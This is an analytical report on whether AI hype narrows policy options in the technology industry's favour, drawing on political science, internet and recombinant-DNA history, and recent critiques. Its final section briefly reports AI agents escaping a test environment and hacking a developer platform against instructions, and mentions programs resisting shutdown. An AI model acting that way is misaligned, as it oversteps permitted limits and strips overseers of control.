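# Does AI hype narrow policy debate in the technology industry's favour?

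## The claim, and how defining a problem limits the choice of policies

Artificial intelligence became a major subject for legislatures after chatbots reached a mass public in late 2022, while the companies building it were predicting much more powerful systems soon. Critics of the industry argue that these predictions affect policy whether or not they come true. In their view, once a government accepts that AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution is only a few years away, it stops considering many of the measures open to it, and those it still considers mostly suit the companies. Others answer that no government can prepare for such AI without taking the possibility seriously.

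Some versions of this criticism are broader than others. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings of a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach argues that the witnesses, most of them from the technology industry, told stories about AI's past and future that made some kinds of regulation look sensible and others infeasible or even anti-American. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues more broadly that the promotion of artificial general intelligence presents one future as unavoidable, which justifies haste and steers regulators. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a short brief for public agencies, makes the more everyday complaint that attention to the most extreme long-term outcomes, wonderful or terrible, hides the smaller problems AI causes now, such as errors and discrimination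 in hiring and lending.

### The terms of the dispute

Hype consists of claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence for them and attract money, attention or political support. Coyne describes it as a gap between speculated and actual capability, and places AI near the top of the "hype cycle", a consultancy's chart on which expectations rise sharply, collapse and then settle. Scholars of innovation have mostly studied what expectations bring about once people hold them. *Comparing technological hype cycles*, by van Lente, Spitters and Peine, contrasts this research with the work of consultants, who offer such charts to guide investment. Whether a claim is exaggerated and what effect it has are separate questions, and even a wild exaggeration may leave policy unchanged. Calling a claim hype also does not show that it is false, since a claim can go beyond its evidence and still turn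 out to be true.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, but companies define it differently. Leach compares OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", with one from Google that refers to mimicking the cognitive abilities of the human brain. A system could take over most paid office work and still lack abilities that small children have. A labour ministry would then face an emergency by OpenAI's definition, while a sceptic who preferred Google's could truthfully say that AGI had not arrived. An official who agrees that "AGI is near" has therefore accepted a rather vague claim, and somebody else may later decide what it means.

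The term "transformative AI" avoids part of this trouble because it describes only effects. It means AI whose consequences for society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, however it works internally. The central claim in the dispute, which this report calls the premise, is that transformative AI is likely within a few years. Much talk about AGI fits what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "deep hype", promises so remote and open-ended that nobody can check them in the present. The premise differs because it is a forecast that can be checked within a few years.

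Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies' influence leads regulation to serve them at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries often want regulation because they can use it to keep competitors out. A rule that helps both companies and the public does not qualify as capture, and neither does a bad rule that officials devised on their own. The critics' claim about AI also includes things that capture leaves out, such as subsidies and the absence of regulation. A better term for what they have in mind is "industry-favouring outcome", meaning a policy that gives AI companies more money, resources or legal protection, or fewer duties, than a realistic alternative would.

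### Four links in a chain

The claim holds only if industry promotes the premise, policymakers adopt it, some options drop out of debate as a result, and the remaining options favour industry. Different evidence is relevant to each condition.

| Link | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry promotes the premise | Companies press short timelines on officials, in testimony, lobbying and public statements, more than other groups do | Companies play the premise down or disagree about it; academics, civil servants or campaigners do most of the pressing |
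| Policymakers take it up | Official papers repeat the premise and build plans on it, with a traceable route back to companies | Officials reach it from other sources, or use the words and plan as before |
| Options drop out as a result | Options with real backing vanish after the premise gains ground, and survive where it does not | The options had vanished earlier, or remain in play, or new ones join them |
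| What remains favours industry | Surviving measures leave companies better off than a realistic alternative would | Surviving measures impose duties and costs that companies fought |

The hardest part of the claim to prove is "as a result". A parliament may hear a great deal about AGI in the same year that it drops a licensing bill, but it may have dropped the bill because of an election. Only a comparison can show whether the talk of AGI made the difference, either between the same parliament before and after it or between two governments that differ in how far they believe the premise. The causal chain can also hold only in part. If independent scientists persuaded a government that transformative AI was close, and the government then gave the companies cheap land and electricity, the industry would have benefited from a belief that it had not spread.

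A policy can suit the companies without being their doing, although critics sometimes argue backwards from this last link as if it must be. Interests may coincide, as when a defence ministry wants large data centres for its own reasons. Inaction also favours whoever dislikes regulation, and legislatures fail to act on many subjects that nobody has hyped. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives a less obvious reason not to infer influence from outcomes, the "rule of anticipated reactions", which it borrows from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills that a majority already likes, they will all pass, but that record is no evidence of the president's power. Companies that ask for what lawmakers were ready to give will have a similar record. Conversely, a law that an industry opposed to the end may still be much milder than the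 one it managed to prevent.

### Power over the list of options

Political scientists were debating how to detect this kind of influence long before anyone applied the question to AI. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, an address to the American Political Science Association, Schattschneider (1957) argued that the two sides in politics do not agree beforehand on the question, as they would in a debate. "The definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power," he said, because whoever defines the alternatives also decides which conflicts a society will have, and some groups are bound to do better in one conflict than in another. He called organisation "the mobilization of bias". A modern society contains billions of potential conflicts, and its institutions let a few through and stop the rest, often just by providing no forum in which to fight them and no agency with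 the authority to act.

In the same address, Schattschneider argued that intense conflicts push less intense ones aside. He concluded that the greatest danger to a cause is usually a larger conflict over something else, which draws the public away, rather than its declared opponents. By this reasoning, a quarrel as large as the one over whether machines will remake or destroy civilisation should crowd out a dispute over software that rejects job applicants. But Schattschneider presented this as a point of view that could not be proved, and he gave no method for telling whether crowding out has happened in a particular case.

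Bachrach and Baratz tried to turn the insight into something researchers could use. They criticised studies that identified the powerful by seeing who won on contested issues, such as Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, which concluded that no single elite ruled the city. Such studies count only the fights that take place. Bachrach and Baratz wanted to include the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues. They defined a non-decision situation as one in which prevailing values, accepted rules, power relations or instruments of force effectively prevent grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. A non-decision occurs, for example, when nobody drafts a licensing scheme for AI because everyone concerned assumes it would get nowhere, whereas a committee that votes down such a scheme has decided not to act.

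Their illustration comes from a study of a small American town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had real grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. They kept quiet even though nobody had ruled against them.

Bachrach and Baratz concede that nobody can see a non-decision itself, but they argue that an observer can see the two things that produce it, a latent issue (such as the administrators' grievance) and the bias that suppresses it. This sets a sensible standard for AI policy. An option's absence from the agenda proves very little, since nearly every conceivable policy is absent from every agenda. A critic has to find people who wanted the option and show what kept them from raising it or kept others from hearing them.

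The same article helps identify what kind of influence is at issue, a question critics of hype tend to overlook. Bachrach and Baratz use the term power only when interests conflict and one side gives way for fear of a penalty. Someone who complies because a message seems reasonable in light of their own values is responding to authority, which is "false" if they believe there are good reasons for the message and there are none. A minister who accepts the premise after weighing sound evidence is therefore not yielding to power, even if some options then become less appealing. If the companies have overstated the evidence, the minister is deferring to false authority. The quality of the forecasts therefore affects whether a narrowing of debate was legitimate, but it cannot settle whether a narrowing occurred.

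The administrators in Springdale knew what they wanted, but the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that the most effective power stops conflict from arising by shaping what people perceive and want, sometimes without the powerful intending or noticing it. On this account, an official who sincerely wants the country to win a race to AGI might be the clearest case of industry influence, but might equally have reached that view by thinking about the matter. People also limit their wishes to what they think is feasible, which looks much the same from outside, and they may publicly profess a consensus that they mock in private. Lukes's idea is the hardest of all to test. A critic who relies on it needs evidence of what officials believed before they heard the industry's case, because otherwise agreement and disagreement would both count as proof.

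### How attention arrives, and what frames leave out

In these theories, the powerful guard the agenda. Luck and timing matter more in the account that John Kingdon developed from interviews in Washington. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 1984) starts from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems and solutions arise separately. People promote a solution because they have a stake in it, perhaps a job or a bigger department, and wait for a problem that it might fit. Kingdon's framework has three streams: problems that draw attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning the motives and opportunities of those in office. A major change becomes possible when the three meet in a "window of opportunity". DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the framework as an explanation of policymaking under ambiguity, where people can think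 about the same problem in more than one way.

Policy windows do not stay open long, and most close unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts suddenly to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so advocates may need to have a solution ready. A belief that transformative AI is a few years away makes the time seem even shorter and a finished proposal more valuable. Large companies have staff to write such proposals, but so do research institutes and some campaign groups, and the theory does not guarantee that the companies' proposals will win. It does imply that sudden attention will narrow the choice of policies even when nobody has exaggerated anything. Research on AI hype therefore has to account for this rival explanation.

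Framing describes how a speech or a document narrows debate. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its causes, make a moral judgement and suggest remedies. During the cold war, American news about a foreign civil war could do all four. It presented the war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

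The premise on its own is an incomplete frame, because it fits incompatible remedies. A government that believes transformative AI is five years away may define the problem as a rival country getting there first, blame slow permits and inadequate funding, judge delay to be irresponsible and conclude that it must build faster. Or it may define the problem as systems that nobody can control, blame companies for racing one another, judge them reckless and propose licences or a halt. Companies would much prefer the first conclusion to most versions of the second. A critic who says that the premise favours industry therefore has to explain why governments attach the first set of causes and remedies to it, or argue that even the second set helps established firms.

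Entman uses two cases to show what frames can do, and only one of them concerns the loss of options. The other is an experiment by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes by the number who would die, only 22 per cent chose it. The wording changed which programme most people chose, but both remained available.

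The debate before the 1991 Gulf War is closer to what critics of AI hype allege. American elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and news coverage offered a choice between immediate war and sanctions, probably followed by war. People disagreed vigorously within those limits, but journalists did not consider other views newsworthy, so those views won few supporters and politicians felt no pressure to widen the choice. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced its readers. This applies to every study of official documents, and especially when the readers are legislators, whose advisers and opponents can bring up what a speech leaves out.

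Exclusions of this kind can last for decades and then end abruptly. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for the book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, followed eight issues across the twentieth century by coding news coverage, congressional records and other series. Each issue has competing images, and public attention tends to settle on one at a time. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to be "too cheap to meter". Two years later the Department of Agriculture persuaded others that it could eradicate the fire ant, and aircraft sprayed pesticide over nearly the whole South. Enthusiasm for a new technology gave the industries and their allies in government time to build institutions that favoured them. Within about two decades the public associated nuclear power with danger and pesticides with cancer, and those arrangements broke down.

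Both sides of the AI dispute can use this history. It supports the suspicion that an industry benefits from public excitement, but it also shows that well-defended industries can lose. It is less clear how much a later reversal can repair. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that people have the widest choice when they first introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit fix the early decisions. With nuclear power, for example, utilities had already built the reactors when the public changed its mind.

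### When a promise becomes a requirement

Scholars of innovation have a separate account of how talk about the future constrains people in the present. *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) centrally argues that promises turn into requirements. If enough people accept a loose picture of what a technology will do, they stop treating it as a statement to check and start treating it as a task. Funders pay for projects, the projects need specifications, and engineers must then meet those specifications. By then, a firm or ministry that stays out has to justify itself, because everyone else is acting as though the technology will exist. Van Lente illustrates the cultural side of this process with the worldwide race for high-definition television.

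A government goes through the same steps when it moves from "AI will transform the economy" to "we must have our own AI industry", and then to a list of power stations and data centres that it has to approve. At each step, the debate shifts from whether to do something to how to do it. This can happen without anyone lying, and the original promise may be accurate. The theory therefore helps explain how options disappear but is nearly useless for assigning blame. It also explains little about who gains, since a promise can constrain the people who made it. For example, a company that has told ministers its product will be dangerous may find them asking for safety tests.

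A finding from nanotechnology limits how far the idea applies. According to *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, diffuse, open-ended promises strongly influence policy discussion but can hinder their own fulfilment, because firms hesitate to invest until someone specifies what customers will want. The paper documents such waiting games in organic electronics and nano-enabled drug delivery. AI firms have had little trouble with this; Belsunces Gonçalves cites OpenAI's record funding round as a sign of how much money the promise of AGI attracts. Still, the nanotechnology cases show that a promise can feature in official speeches for years while producing few practical results.

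### The internet as a frontier

Something similar happened with the internet in the United States. Leach draws on the historian Fred Turner, who traced how early enthusiasts applied the counterculture's dislike of hierarchy and bureaucracy to computer networks. They described the internet as an open, democratic "electronic frontier". Turner found that this libertarian and utopian picture had spread to Congress, corporate boardrooms and the homes of ordinary investors by the end of the 1990s.

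Policy moved in the same direction. In 1995 the National Science Foundation retired the publicly funded network that had carried much of the internet's traffic, and commercial carriers took over. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996 Congress declared a policy of preserving a free market on the internet, unfettered by regulation, and protected online services from most liability for what their users posted. On 1 July 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, produced by a group under the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Under the other four, governments should avoid undue restrictions, keep any necessary law minimal and predictable, recognise the internet's special qualities and promote online commerce across borders. The administration preferred that industry regulate itself on privacy,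 but said it would reconsider if that failed.

The sequence is persuasive as an example of narrowing. The frontier metaphor suggested a place without existing law, so old obligations, such as those on telephone companies and broadcasters, looked like intrusions from elsewhere. The European Union had adopted a general data protection law in 1995, so a realistic alternative was available. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked for a privacy statute, but Congress did not pass one, and it passed no general privacy statute in the following twenty years. The idea that individuals should manage their own privacy also lasted. Leach reports the legal scholar Ari Waldman's finding that information industry executives pushed the view of privacy as personal control in every one of more than fifteen hearings before one Senate committee between 2015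 and 2020.

There are good reasons to doubt that the frontier metaphor caused the government's light regulation of the internet. American governments of both parties had been deregulating airlines, trucking and telecommunications since the late 1970s, and trucking was deregulated without being called a frontier. Congress also passed laws governing the internet. It restricted indecent material online in 1996, though the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions days before the Framework appeared. In 1998 it passed laws on children's privacy and digital copyright. The copyright law followed a long fight between media companies and internet providers, which suggests that it makes little sense to treat them as one industry with one interest. The Framework also discussed government regulation of privacy and gave reasons for preferring something else, which in Bachrach and Baratz's terms was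 a decision rather than a nondecision.

On balance, the case supports a modest version of the critics' claim. The frontier image probably made a lightly regulated internet easier to defend and rules borrowed from older media harder to propose, but an administration with the same economic views might well have reached the same policy without it. Predictions about the internet may have closed off policy options even though they were mostly right. Investors in the late 1990s expected growth to continue without limit, and, as Coyne recalls, the dot-com crash ended that belief, but the internet did transform commerce as predicted.

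### Asilomar and the question of containment

The second precedent concerns recombinant DNA, a technique for joining DNA from different organisms that biologists developed in the early 1970s. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those that live in the human gut. Colleagues feared that such bacteria might escape and spread, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better.

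About 140 people, nearly all of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. The organisers confined the programme to laboratory safety, leaving aside the genetic alteration of human beings and the use of the technique in weapons. Within those limits, the meeting produced a practical scheme that matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow, and others were biological, such as the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into guidelines, which bound the researchers it funded but not private companies.

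The result fits Entman's four functions. The problem was accidental escape, the cause was poor containment, the scientists who had raised the alarm were acting responsibly, and the remedy was better containment. Each element implied that people with laboratory expertise should decide. This framing left out questions about ownership, commercial use and public consent, although they had already arisen. Stanford had applied for a patent on a basic recombinant technique three months before the meeting, and one of its inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. When members of Congress proposed binding legislation in 1977, many biologists campaigned against it, pointing to the guidelines already in force, which the scientists who raised the alarm had largely written. No bill passed.

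On the opposite reading, the scientists were unlikely to have been seeking favours, because they stopped some of their own most promising work before anyone had come to harm. A meeting of a few days could hardly have settled the ethics of altering human beings, and it settled anything at all partly because its programme was narrow. States had already negotiated a separate convention against biological weapons, which entered into force in March 1975. Other bodies later took up other questions. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings in 1976, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and passed its own ordinance the next year. The federal government later added members of the public to the committee that oversaw the guidelines, and a presidential commission reported on human genetic engineering in 1982. Meanwhile, the feared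 epidemics did not occur, and the National Institutes of Health gradually relaxed its rules.

Asilomar is good evidence that a warning can narrow a debate as effectively as a boast, and that the people who issue the warning gain a strong claim to define the remedy. Later hearings and commissions show that the narrowing was partial and, on some questions, temporary. Asilomar is much weaker evidence for the critics' argument about industry. In February 1975 the biotechnology industry barely existed, and the scientists who defined the problem were mostly university researchers, few of whom could have known how much money the technique would make.

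## The argument that accepting the premise favours industry

Critics have described at least five ways belief in imminent transformative AI could help the companies building it. The belief may draw attention away from harms that AI already does, justify public spending on data centres, make development look unstoppable, lead people to treat company engineers as experts on everything, or lead to safety rules that only large firms can afford to follow. A single essay often makes several of these arguments at once, although the effects they describe would lead to different laws. The general complaint dates from soon after ChatGPT's release. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made it in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, in September 2023.

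### Attention shifts from present harms to future ones

The most common version of the critics' case starts from the fact that officials can deal with only so many problems at once. Executives warn that future AI could destroy civilisation, and governments respond by creating institutions and legal duties while neglecting rules for the software that already screens job applicants and directs warehouse workers. Companies benefit because the neglected rules would cost them money now.

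O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, finds this pattern in three places. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and competition, but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to study extreme risks. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates present harms, also has a section on risks from the most powerful models. In all three cases governments added future dangers to their agendas, but O'Sullivan does not show that they dropped anything else. The new duties also applied to the companies that the argument says benefit.

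AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, has tried to supply the missing sequence of events. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who from 1953 fought regulation by asking for more research into harms that scientists had already found. It argues that AI executives instead point to much larger harms that have not happened yet. American and European official documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from an open letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Seconds later, she praised American companies' voluntary rules.

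That speech is a good example of the two ideas appearing together, but the rest of the timeline is weaker. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later. But the Act the EU adopted in 2024 included duties for recruitment software, and the Commission first proposed delaying them in November 2025, when European leaders were worried about falling behind economically.

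In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the same organisation, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that companies might find distant risks convenient because such risks do not threaten their business model. They reason that profits continue if AI stays under control, and no longer matter if it escapes control and kills everyone. This is true of the risk itself, but the policies it might lead to could still threaten profits. A moratorium on training large models, for example, would hurt the companies long before anyone learned whether the danger was real.

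Loi and colleagues also object to how longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today, calculate the expected harm of extinction. Longtermists multiply the chance of extinction by the number of people who would otherwise live. If a trillion people could live in the future, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the whole present population. Loi and colleagues consider the probabilities falsely precise, because they come from asking experts about something unprecedented. But if extinction could come soon, a government can worry about it without counting future generations. A 10 per cent chance within a decade means an expected loss of about 800 million people who are already alive, though the 10 per cent may still be guesswork.

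### Future benefits justify present costs

In a 2025 chapter on "AGI mythology", the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Anyone who expects AGI to solve humanity's hardest problems can justify nearly any expense or harm involved in building it. The institute's main example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. On this reasoning, AGI offers the best chance of a solution, so governments should allow more data centres. The money then goes to the few firms that already control the data, computing power and routes to customers.

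O'Sullivan adds that if the promised breakthroughs arrive, private investors keep the gains, but if they do not, the public is left paying for data centres and an industrial policy designed around them. AI Now cites as a precedent the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars on ambitious AI research in the 1980s, partly from fear of Japan, and missed its own targets. This precedent only partly supports the critics. As AI Now points out, the programme relied on more computing power and data. That approach worked much better decades later, so the Reagan administration may simply have funded it too early.

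This argument about spending is easier to defend than the one about attention, because it can hold even if every policy option stays under discussion and everyone is sincere. A minister who sincerely overestimates AGI can still give a company cheap electricity. But the minister could instead spend the money on public computing centres for universities, which would reduce the companies' advantage. Critics therefore need to show that governments chose private firms over such alternatives because of the promise of AGI.

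### Development comes to seem unavoidable

Loi and colleagues describe how a guess about the future comes to limit policy. Somebody assumes that AGI will exist, with some probability, and officials then plan around it as a fact instead of treating it as one outcome to encourage or prevent. They discuss how to make superintelligence share human values and no longer discuss which AI systems people want. O'Sullivan writes that once people accept AGI as inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built". AI Now adds that each company can say that if it does not build AGI, a competitor will, and governments make the same argument about China.

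Van Lente described a similar process in which promises become requirements, but here the critics think companies encourage it on purpose. O'Sullivan notes that for decades researchers have predicted human-level AI in five to twenty years, which is close enough to attract investment but far enough off to postpone accountability. A company that names a date only a few years ahead loses much of this protection because people will remember the date.

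The argument is weakest where it moves from "likely" to "inevitable". As an example of determinism, Loi and colleagues quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write that business can continue as usual only if current trends in AI "effectively grind to a halt". Their statement is conditional, so it leaves open the possibility that the trends will stop. Trends in computing depend on chips, electricity and permits, all of which governments can withhold. Someone who believes the premise has more reason than a sceptic to consider withholding them.

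AI Now replies, in effect, that this possibility has not widened the debate. It argues that talk of existential risk has reduced the discussion to a choice between speeding up and slowing down, and has pushed out broader questions about AI's place in society. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev count three dominant groups: people worried about extinction, people who want AI unleashed, and critical scholars concerned with present harms, which would make the critics one of the main voices in the debate.

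### Engineers become the experts on everything

If the most important fact about medicine is that AGI will soon transform it, a hospital regulator might consult AI engineers before nurses. AI Now argues that giving engineers priority reverses a decade of effort by people who know particular places and professions, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI and parents who oppose facial recognition in schools. As an example of what outsiders can miss, it describes a *Nature* paper reporting that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon found systematic errors in the paper's analysis.

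O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn about their own products present themselves as reluctant guardians whom society cannot do without, while citizens hear that the subject is too technical for them and that slowing down would be irresponsible. O'Sullivan answers that nobody needs to understand combustion engines to debate transport policy.

Technical advisers also come from outside the companies. Both O'Sullivan and Loi and colleagues discuss at length effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through explicit calculation and has funded much work on AI risk. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the movement, directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that its fellowship scheme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that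 a well-funded group helped to spread the premise, but it only weakly supports the claim that industry did, unless the critics can also show that the movement's advice served the companies.

### Safety rules keep out small rivals

The last version applies Stigler's theory of regulation to AI. Once officials believe that advanced AI is dangerous, they require licences, tests and audits. A $5 million audit costs a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.05 per cent of that revenue, but it could use up everything a start-up has raised. Developers who give their models away have no revenue to pay for it. Competitors and investors make this argument at least as often as campaigners do. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, said in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to get rules that would damage open-source rivals.

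Whether this happens depends on the details of the rule. Biden's order, for example, required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more computing than any publicly known model had used at the time. Start-ups were far below that threshold. A licence for every developer would have been a much better example of a barrier, so a critic has to check which companies a rule burdens.

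### Six traps in pursuing AGI

Part of the critics' case comes from a dispute about the purpose of research. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) identify six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals. They argue that talk of AGI worsens each of these existing traps. Salvaggio (2025), a co-author, then rewrote the list for politicians in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, presenting it as a personal interpretation that the other co-authors may not share.

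| Trap | What goes wrong in research | Salvaggio's application to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared term hides disagreement about goals | Officials debate AGI without agreeing on what it is |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts and poor experiments produce claims that nobody can refute | Almost any new product can pass for a step towards AGI |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat political and ethical choices as technical ones | Disputes over values shrink to a technical problem of "alignment" |
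| Goal lottery | Incentives, circumstances or luck decide the goals, whatever their merit | Governments lock in technology shaped by the data and money at hand |
| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions | Governments delay climate measures in the hope that AGI will find an answer |
| Normalized exclusion | Communities and other disciplines have no part in choosing goals | Trade unions have little say over technology meant to transform work |

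The evidence is clearest for the illusion of consensus. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is very different from OpenAI's public definition. They also quote Mueller, who calls AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". Salvaggio examines a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Their description of AGI shifted from systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, to "extraordinarily capable" systems, to systems that could replace people in demanding jobs.

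Salvaggio also cites a survey in which most AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI, and argues that governments should distrust AGI-centred proposals from industry. The original paper supports this only indirectly, because it concerns how researchers set goals and does not test whether governments that talk about AGI adopt policies that suit companies. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also admit they cannot rule out that better definitions, such as a scale of levels like the one engineers use for self-driving cars, could rescue AGI as a goal. But they argue that the word has so many utopian and dystopian associations that interested parties can use it to ask for more power and resources, however carefully researchers define it.

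### A table of incentives

The forum post *AGI Hype* sets out the suspicion about industry in a table. It compares how companies would fare under policies aimed at AGI and under policies aimed at "narrow AI" (tools for well-defined tasks), both if AGI arrived and if it did not.

| | Policies target narrow AI | Policies target AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI happens | The technology falls outside existing policy and takes societies by surprise. For industry: unclear | Regulation may help, depending on the speed and scale of change. For industry: unclear |
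| AGI doesn't happen | Policy shapes how people really use AI and may limit the industry's power. For industry: negative | Companies profit from ordinary AI with few guardrails. For industry: positive |

The author concludes that AGI-focused policy is the industry's best option, because it benefits the industry if AGI never arrives, and if AGI does arrive, today's business models will probably no longer be viable under any policy.

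The argument depends mostly on the bottom right cell, which is correct only if AGI policy places no burden on companies when AGI fails to arrive. Reporting duties might be a small burden, but a licensing system or a cap on computing would restrict companies however capable their models turned out to be. The cell is also correct only if governments leave ordinary AI alone while they prepare for AGI, which is what the critics are trying to prove. "Negative" is too simple for the bottom left cell, because rules for narrow AI could protect large firms from competitors, just as safety rules could.

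The word "unclear" makes the cells for a world with AGI sound more neutral than they are. If there is no policy for AGI, its owners might become extremely rich, at least for a while, or a frightened government might seize their laboratories. A policy for AGI might give the owners public money or ban their product.

The conclusion depends on these possibilities. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives. Let *a* be what a company gains from AGI-focused policy, compared with narrow policy, if AGI arrives, and let *b* be the same gain if it does not. The company should prefer AGI-focused policy when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than zero. The post treats *a* as roughly zero and *b* as positive, so the company should prefer it unless AGI is certain. But suppose that *b* is 1 and *a* is −2, because AGI policy would include strict limits on the finished product. The company should then prefer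 it only if *p* is below one third. With these numbers, the incentive is strongest for executives who privately doubt that AGI is coming and disappears for those who believe what they say in public. The post concedes that nobody can produce evidence of the executives' intentions.

One commenter on the post complained that when people argue that AGI is near and deadly and that AI development should therefore stop, policymakers and funders accept the forecast but ignore the call to stop. Hype may explain this reaction, but it does not make the forecast less likely. The commenter asked whether the author's policies would still make sense if AGI were imminent, and suggested that they might, because rules for current harms could also reduce later ones if both arise in similar ways.

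The author answered that governments should neither dismiss AGI nor rely on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for information about it. They should review evidence from the whole field and divide their effort among short-, medium- and long-term risks. This position is sensible. It is also much more modest than the table, because it allows a government to conclude that AGI is very likely.

### Criti-hype and the argument in *Jacobin*

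In *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2021) gave the name "criti-hype" to critics' habit of repeating a company's inflated claims while presenting them as dangers. A blog post, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to investors. A critic who warns that Facebook's advertisements can control people's minds is repeating the sales pitch. Vinsel was writing about critics of technology in general, but people now use the word against the industry's own warnings. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised the term in February 2023.

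In September 2026 the American socialist magazine *Jacobin* published a dispute over whether warnings of extinction are hype. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at the company, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Richard Seymour, a British writer, responded in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Seymour accepts that both men are sincere, but argues that their warning still signals to investors that the work is supremely important, and that it lets conscientious people excuse the work by saying they must build the technology before reckless people do. Serazio (2026) made a similar argument the next month in the business magazine *Fortune*, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s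 still a savvy sales pitch*.

Seymour also attacks the idea behind the warnings, arguing that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. On this account, researchers speak of goals because that helps them predict what a model will do, but then wrongly treat those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Even if this is good philosophy, a program that resists shutdown is a problem for regulators whether or not it wants anything.

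Leigh Phillips (2026) took the other side in the same magazine with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, a response to a post in which Seymour had dismissed AI risk as "100 percent bullshit". Phillips admits that suspicion is reasonable after the excitement over cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and after several apocalypses that never came, but argues that past false alarms do not prove there is no danger now. Phillips points out that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, despite instructions to stay off the internet. Independent researchers and public officials, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had also raised alarms.

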